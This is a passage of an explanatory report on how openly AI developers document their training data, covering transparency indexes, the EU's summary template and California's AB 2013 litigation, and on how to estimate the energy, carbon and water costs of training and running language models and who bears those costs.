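| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |

Nearly all developers publish the size of their corpus, but very few publish its composition. A developer could also meet the criterion for languages without mentioning Basque, Yoruba or any other small language. Developers must explain how they identified languages, but they only have to give the share of each language that makes up at least 1% of the data. In HPLT 3.0, 1% is 300 billion tokens, and Basque has about a hundredth of that.

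Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of successive releases, each pair from the same family. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. Across all pairs, later releases lost 38 points on individual criteria and gained 28. This is weak evidence of a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would occur about a third of the time. Older releases have also had longer to collect documentation, and a newer release got credit for an old description only if its developer stated that it still applied. The results do support Islam and Zaman's narrower conclusion that later releases are not reliably better documented.

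For the first Llama model, Meta listed seven data sources with their shares, from Common Crawl (67%) and C4 (15%) down to Stack Exchange (2%). For Llama 3.1, it gave only four broad categories: general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, code, and multilingual text. Llama 3.1 scores two points higher than Llama 2, mainly because Meta described its filtering better, but readers can learn more about whose text was used from the report on the first model.

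The 24 criteria come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment that also covers companies with closed models. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, from training data to policies for users. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36. Training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least.

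Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its criteria and made several stricter, so the drop from 58 does not mean that companies withdrew a third of what they had published. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report did fall, though, from 74% to 30%.

Readers can also learn little about representation from a high total. Twenty of the 100 criteria concern data, and only one of those is about languages. None covers who wrote the text or which groups' pages the filters removed.

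### OLMo 3 and closed models

OLMo 3 scored 17 out of 24 in Islam and Zaman's audit of 41 releases. It was the only release to get credit for naming its crawler and explaining how sites could opt out, and one of three to get credit for describing the mix of subjects or sites. It got no credit for describing the mix of languages. No release got credit for outside access to the data, because the rules require a named independent organisation with access. The lack of credit is misleading for OLMo 3, whose corpus anyone can download. An outsider can run a language classifier over the data to calculate each language's share, or search for a community's website, count its pages and read them.

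None of this is possible with a closed model. OpenAI's public summary of its training data lists broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Nobody could tell from such a list how much Yoruba the corpus contains, or whether it contains any.

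Fully open models are rare even among models that people call open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. All 14 fully open releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met a similar criterion, so the two studies must have examined largely different models. Well-documented models are valuable for research, but findings about them may not hold for the assistants most people use.

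### The EU's public summary

Two laws now require developers of closed models to publish information about their training data. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content of general-purpose models, including open ones. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Developers use it to report the amount of data in very wide bands (for text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens) and to describe the data's languages. They also name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled by amount of content, and explain how they respected publishers' opt-outs and removed illegal material.

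The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The list of domains could reveal some absences from the corpus. A national newspaper or broadcaster is usually large enough to be in the top 10%, so a reader would notice if it were missing and could see which publishers' refusals had changed the corpus. The list wouldn't show whether small sites were included. If a developer crawled 20 million domains, it would name only the two million largest, so a small blog about ageism would be missing from the list whether or not the crawler had collected it.

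The description of languages is more useful because it can at least show that a language is absent. But a list of languages without amounts can give the false impression of coverage that Kreutzer and colleagues called representation washing. Developers don't have to report how many pages each filter removed, or whose pages they were, so the summary would not have shown the effect of C4's word list.

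### California's AB 2013

California's law, known as AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
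- the number and general type of data points
- copyright, licences and personal information
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data
- the use of synthetic data

None of the law's 12 topics mentions languages, writers or gaps. A developer might describe languages under general characteristics, but the law doesn't require it to. The developer could probably cover the topic of cleaning with one sentence saying that it removed low-quality text to improve its model. The law therefore requires even less disclosure than the EU's template about whose voices are missing.

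AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis named the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that the California justice department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that revealing trade secrets amounts to taking its property. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to block the law while the case proceeds. xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard arguments on 18 November. By 28 November it had not published a decision, so the law remains in force.

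*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains why the outcome is uncertain. American courts apply a lenient test to some factual disclosures about products and a very strict one to most other compelled speech. Bernal chose a test in between, under which a law must directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary to serve it. He thought it was too early to decide whether AB 2013 goes further than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win.

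The law doesn't mention representation, and this has helped it in court. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias, and Bernal rejected this partly because the law doesn't require disclosures about bias. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that a law is easier to defend if it requires facts, such as the sources of the data, than if it requires judgments, such as an assessment of possible bias.

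Under that advice, a law could still require companies to report facts such as the number of tokens in each language and the share of pages from each country that a filter removed, even if the labels contain errors. Readers could then decide what is missing. By contrast, requiring companies to state whether their data overrepresent a dominant viewpoint would demand a judgment. Varieties such as African American English would be harder to include, because classifiers label them badly and any official list of groups would be open to dispute.

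### Developers' reasons for secrecy

The main reason companies give for not disclosing their training data is competition. xAI says in its lawsuit that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later filing, the company added that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals which data to collect. This is plausible, since the choice of text strongly affects how good a model is for a given amount of computing.

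A list of sources can also help copyright holders sue, which companies are less likely to give as a reason for withholding it. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Licences may forbid republishing the text, and a corpus may contain personal information that the developer should not spread further.

California answers that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the appeal court that the information helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that a few large companies control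 what the public can find out about systems that affect what people read, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell models, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies in the index that do so earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing data, computing and other inputs. Business customers may be able to insist on knowing what they are buying in a way that users of a free chatbot cannot. If so, competition alone is unlikely to make consumer companies more open.

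The case for secrecy is much stronger for exact sampling weights, filter settings and lists of sites, which could save a rival months of work, than for summary figures. A table with the number of tokens in each of 200 languages, or the removal rate for pages from each country, would give a rival little to copy and would be useful to speakers of those languages. Developers who won't publish even these figures could let an independent auditor count pages and read samples of the removed text under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then publish removal rates without naming any sites.

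## Counting energy, carbon and water

Bender and colleagues objected to the energy that large models use as well as to the text they learn from. They argued that the people who benefit least from the models suffer most of the environmental harm. Testing this claim requires an estimate of the harm and evidence of who suffers it.

### From chips to tonnes of carbon

Patterson and colleagues set out the calculation in two steps:

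energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. Most of the electricity that doesn't reach them goes to cooling. The American average was 1.59 in 2020, while Google's data centres now average about 1.1.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips at 700 watts each for 90 days, with an overhead of 1.1. The chips draw 7,000 kilowatts for 2,160 hours. Multiplying by the overhead gives about 16.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 16.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh). That is about 13 times the 1.29 GWh that Patterson and colleagues calculated for GPT-3, along with emissions of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

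The emissions depend heavily on where the electricity comes from.

| Electricity for the same run | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| A grid that burns a lot of coal and gas | 0.4 | 6,650 |
| The grids that supplied Google in 2024, on average | 0.345 | 5,740 |
| The same grids, after Google's clean-energy purchases | 0.094 | 1,560 |
| A grid that runs almost entirely on clean power | 0.03 | 500 |

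The two middle rows describe the same electricity. Under the usual accounting rules, a company can subtract clean energy it bought elsewhere. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a data centre in Georgia that offsets fossil power used in July with clean power from Montana in November. Such purchases can pay for new wind and solar farms, but they do not change what the local power station burns that day. It therefore matters which of the two figures a company quotes.

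### What the calculation omits

The calculation covers only the final training run. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of a language-processing model that took six months to develop. The project used 4,789 training jobs and about 240,000 hours of chip time. Training the model once took 120 hours, so counting only one run would have missed 99.95% of the computing. The ratio of total computing to the final run must be far lower for the largest models, because no developer could repeat a three-month run 2,000 times. Patterson and colleagues cite a project whose experiments used about as much computing as the final run. Including experiments at that ratio would double the figures in the table.

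The calculation also leaves out the manufacture of the chips. Most published estimates disclose little about it, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). Google's accounts suggest that chip manufacture matters a great deal. The company's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 while its operational emissions fell by 2% (Google, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*), but its supply-chain emissions rose by 25% (PPC Land, *Google cuts operational emissions*). *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) puts the rise in total emissions at 18%, the largest that Google has reported, and attributes it largely to the manufacture of AI hardware.

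Water is missing too. Google's data centres evaporate about 1.15 litres of water for every kWh their computers use. At that rate the example run would consume 17 million litres, about seven Olympic swimming pools. Mukherjee (2026) explains in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that Google's published figures do not count the water power stations use.

### The estimate that was 88 times too high

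The highest emissions estimate that Bender and colleagues cited came from Strubell and colleagues. It was for an automated search in which Google researchers had a program try 15,000 candidate designs for a translation model. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. Patterson and colleagues, who included the people who had run the search, later recalculated the figure.

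| Calculation | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | 284 |
| With the small test models that the search really used | 15.2 |
| With the chips and data centre that it really used | 3.2 |

The program tested smaller versions of each design on an eighth as much data per step, which took almost 19 times less computing than the full-size tests Strubell and colleagues had assumed. They had also assumed ordinary graphics processors in an average American data centre. Google used its own chips, which did over three times as much work per unit of electricity, in a data centre with a lower energy overhead.

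Patterson and colleagues concede that the original paper on the search scattered the necessary details over several sections. Poor documentation partly caused the error, so although the error undermines one of Bender and colleagues' figures, it supports their demand for better records.

Newspapers made matters worse by presenting the 284 tonnes, an estimate for a search for a model design, as the emissions from training one model. Researchers run such a search once and can then reuse the design. Using this design to train a chatbot called Meena saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

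The correction does not change the financial estimate. Strubell and colleagues calculated the $150,000 figure, which Bender and colleagues also quoted, from the rental price of about 32,600 hours on Google's chips. Patterson and colleagues arrived at almost exactly the same number of hours, so the error was only in the conversion to carbon.

Bender and colleagues had cited a bad example, but emissions from training were real and growing. The paper that made the correction also gives a figure of 552 tonnes for a single training run of GPT-3, nearly twice the discredited figure.

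### What companies report now

The largest American AI companies disclose almost nothing about their emissions or climate targets, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised in Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). Two developers, Google and the French company Mistral AI, have published detailed figures for the use of their assistants. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured Gemini in operation in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, and Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model.

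| | Google: median text prompt | Mistral: answer of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 watt-hours | Not given |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, partly because Google subtracted its clean-energy purchases and Mistral did not. Without that subtraction, Google's figure would be 0.093 g (0.083 g from electricity and 0.01 g from hardware and other sources), and the ratio would fall to about 12. The remaining gap could come from Mistral's longer answers, larger model or less efficient equipment. Mistral also warns that it had to approximate the impact of making the chips because nobody had published a reliable inventory.

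Google's figure describes the median text prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues chose because a few very demanding prompts would pull up the average. The median is reasonable for telling a user the footprint of one question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total. Google still relies on these May 2025 measurements in its 2026 sustainability pages, although people now use assistants for much longer tasks.

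OpenAI has disclosed less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what the figure includes. Outsiders can only estimate the energy use of closed models. The Sustainable AI Group released a new method for this, CLEER, in September 2026.

### Why total use rises as each task gets cheaper

Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. Most of the reduction came from more efficient models, including small ones trained using larger ones, and some came from keeping the chips busier. Yet Google's total electricity demand rose by 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025.

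Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the energy for a given task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. It also reports that the major developers' active users tripled in a year, and that new uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

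A small share of such tasks is enough to outweigh the savings. A hundred simple prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each use 24 watt-hours. If one of them is replaced by an agent's task that uses 1,000 times as much energy, the total rises to 264 watt-hours, 11 times as much. Simple queries use little electricity by comparison. The IEA calculates that replacing every ordinary web search with a simple AI text query would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity.

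Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Use by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50%. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world total.

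In 2025, the world's data centres used 29,000 times as much electricity as the 16.6 GWh training run.

Whether training or use takes more energy depends on how popular a model is. At 0.24 watt-hours each, 69 billion prompts would use as much electricity as the example run. An assistant that answers a billion prompts a day would reach that number in ten weeks, while a research model that answers 10,000 a day would need 19,000 years. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 industry estimates that put use at 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing. Those estimates predate chat assistants and the long reinforcement learning runs now common, so they are a poor guide to the current split between training and use.

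Mistral's study also leaves unclear how much of Large 2's footprint came from training and how much from use. It gives the footprint of training as 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 281,000 cubic metres of water, but adds "after 18 months of usage". *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions for Mistral Large* attributes the whole amount to training, while The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* includes 18 months of operation. If training alone caused all 20,400 tonnes, users would have to request 18 billion answers of 400 tokens before emissions from use equalled those from training. Mistral AI recommends that developers publish the impact of training and of each answer, but would let them choose whether to disclose how the total divides between training and use.

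### Who bears the climate cost

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a data centre in Ohio does as much damage in the Maldives as a tonne from the Maldives. The climate half of Bender and colleagues' claim therefore depends on who gains from the models, who suffers most from warming, and how large the emissions are, not on where the data centres are.

The gains from AI seem to go mainly to richer people. The IEA's modelling suggests that any boost to economic growth from AI would be mostly in high-income countries, particularly the United States. Speakers of many small languages also get worse answers and pay more for them, because their text takes more tokens.

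Some large models have served such speakers well, though. Patterson and colleagues describe a Google model that translates 100 languages into English. Training it took 24 megawatt-hours and emitted 4.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's emissions. Translation improved more for languages with little data, such as Yoruba, than for Spanish. The model helps Yoruba speakers make themselves understood in English, but it does not translate English texts into Yoruba. It is also evidence that large models don't always benefit English speakers at everyone else's expense.

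The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. In *BRIEFING*, a critic's summary of the evidence, Joshi (2026) argues that AI may already emit more over its whole life cycle than all international aviation. The two figures cover different emissions, since the IEA counts data centres that do no AI work and Joshi includes emissions beyond the electricity supply.

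The claim about climate is broadly right, then, but it also applies to most uses of fossil energy in rich countries, including flying and air conditioning. Showing that language models are especially unfair would require comparing their benefits and emissions with those of other industries for each group of people.

### Who bears the local cost

Noise, exhaust fumes, water shortages and higher electricity bills affect people who live near a data centre or share its grid. Many of these people live in the United States, where AI is widely used, so the local and climate burdens fall on different people.

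*Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), reports that American developers are building 21 large AI data centres, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. An area that wide can include wealthy suburbs, poor neighbourhoods and farmland, so the distance does not show whether poorer people live closest to the sites.

Air pollution is likely to become more important because developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning to burn natural gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such generation by 2030, most of it in the United States. Buying clean energy elsewhere can improve a company's carbon accounts, but it doesn't reduce the pollution that people near the site breathe.

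Local and climate interests can conflict over water. Cooling a data centre with air protects the local water supply but tends to use more electricity than cooling it by evaporating water. Elsworth and colleagues say that Google's new data centres in places with scarce water will normally use air. Residents can influence this choice. PPC Land reports that Google's new data centre at Horndal in Sweden will use air cooling instead of water from a nearby lake, which residents had worried about for years.

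A new data centre can raise or lower electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and supplies 1,000 GWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then adds 200 GWh of demand. If the grid has spare capacity and its costs stay the same, the price falls to 8.3 cents. If the grid needs new lines and power stations that cost $50 million a year, the price rises to 12.5 cents, unless the regulator makes the data centre pay for them.

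Kauf compared changes in electricity demand and prices between 2019 and 2024 across American states and countries in Europe and Asia, and concluded that growing demand does not necessarily raise prices. However, statewide averages can hide increases in particular towns, and the comparison ends before the recent surge in construction. The IEA itself warns that data centres can raise prices where grid investment does not keep pace.

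On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on new data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the results. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding.

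The complaints were mostly local. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) lists water and electricity demand, noise, loss of land and pressure on the grid, which voters weighed against jobs and tax revenue. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the results to a years-long campaign by Black environmental organisers, which suggests that some affected communities see the issue as one of racial justice. The votes are good evidence of what residents fear, but measuring the harm would require air samples, water records and bills from before and after construction.

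The measures are also evidence that residents have some power. Ohio, with 21 of them, can keep data centres out of its towns, while people in the Maldives have no vote on the emissions. A local ban may not help those people, because if the developer builds in another state, the noise and fumes move but the emissions stay the same, or rise if the new grid is dirtier. Projects could also move to places whose residents are less able to organise, which would make the local burden more unequal.

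Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The 10,000 chips in the training example and their cooling draw only 7.7 megawatts, so a data centre that held nothing else could fall below all three limits and be built without a vote.

### Would a smaller corpus save much?

A smaller corpus saves energy only if the developer also trains on fewer tokens. Training takes roughly

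6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, where "tokens" includes repeats and "parameters" means those that the model uses for each token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the total that OpenAI published. A carefully chosen corpus that the model reads ten times costs as much as one ten times as large that it reads once.

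Good curation can reduce the number of tokens a model needs. In DatologyAI's loose comparison with other models, curation cut computing by a factor of four to ten. If the saving applied to the example run, emissions at 0.4 kg per kWh would fall from 6,650 tonnes to between 665 and 1,660. Moving the original run to the cleanest grid in the table would cut them to 500 tonnes. A developer can do both, but one with a fixed number of chips may prefer to use the saved computing to train a better model.

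Curation also uses energy. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, compared with six to train on it. Suppose a builder has a model grade every page of a crawl and keeps a tenth of the text. If the grading model were as large as the model being trained, grading would take over three times as much computation as one training pass over the text kept. A grading model a hundredth of that size would add about 3% to the training computation.

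The larger saving may come after release. Mistral AI found that a model's impact is roughly proportional to its size for the same number of tokens, so data that let a smaller model do the same job would save energy on every answer. That saving can justify a longer training run. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, training accounts for 10% of a model's energy and use for 90%. Doubling the training energy while cutting the energy of use by a fifth would reduce the total by 8%. A developer who minimised only the size of the corpus could miss this saving.

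Adding a small language to an existing model takes very little energy. The Yiddish model that Katz and colleagues built on Llama took 207 hours on one graphics processor. At 700 watts and an overhead factor of 1.1, that is about 160 kWh, or 64 kg of carbon dioxide at 0.4 kg per kWh. One passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York emits 19 times as much, by Patterson and colleagues' figures. The 64 kg excludes Llama's pretraining, which Meta had already done. Energy use is therefore a weak reason not to build such a model for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic, if someone can collect the text.
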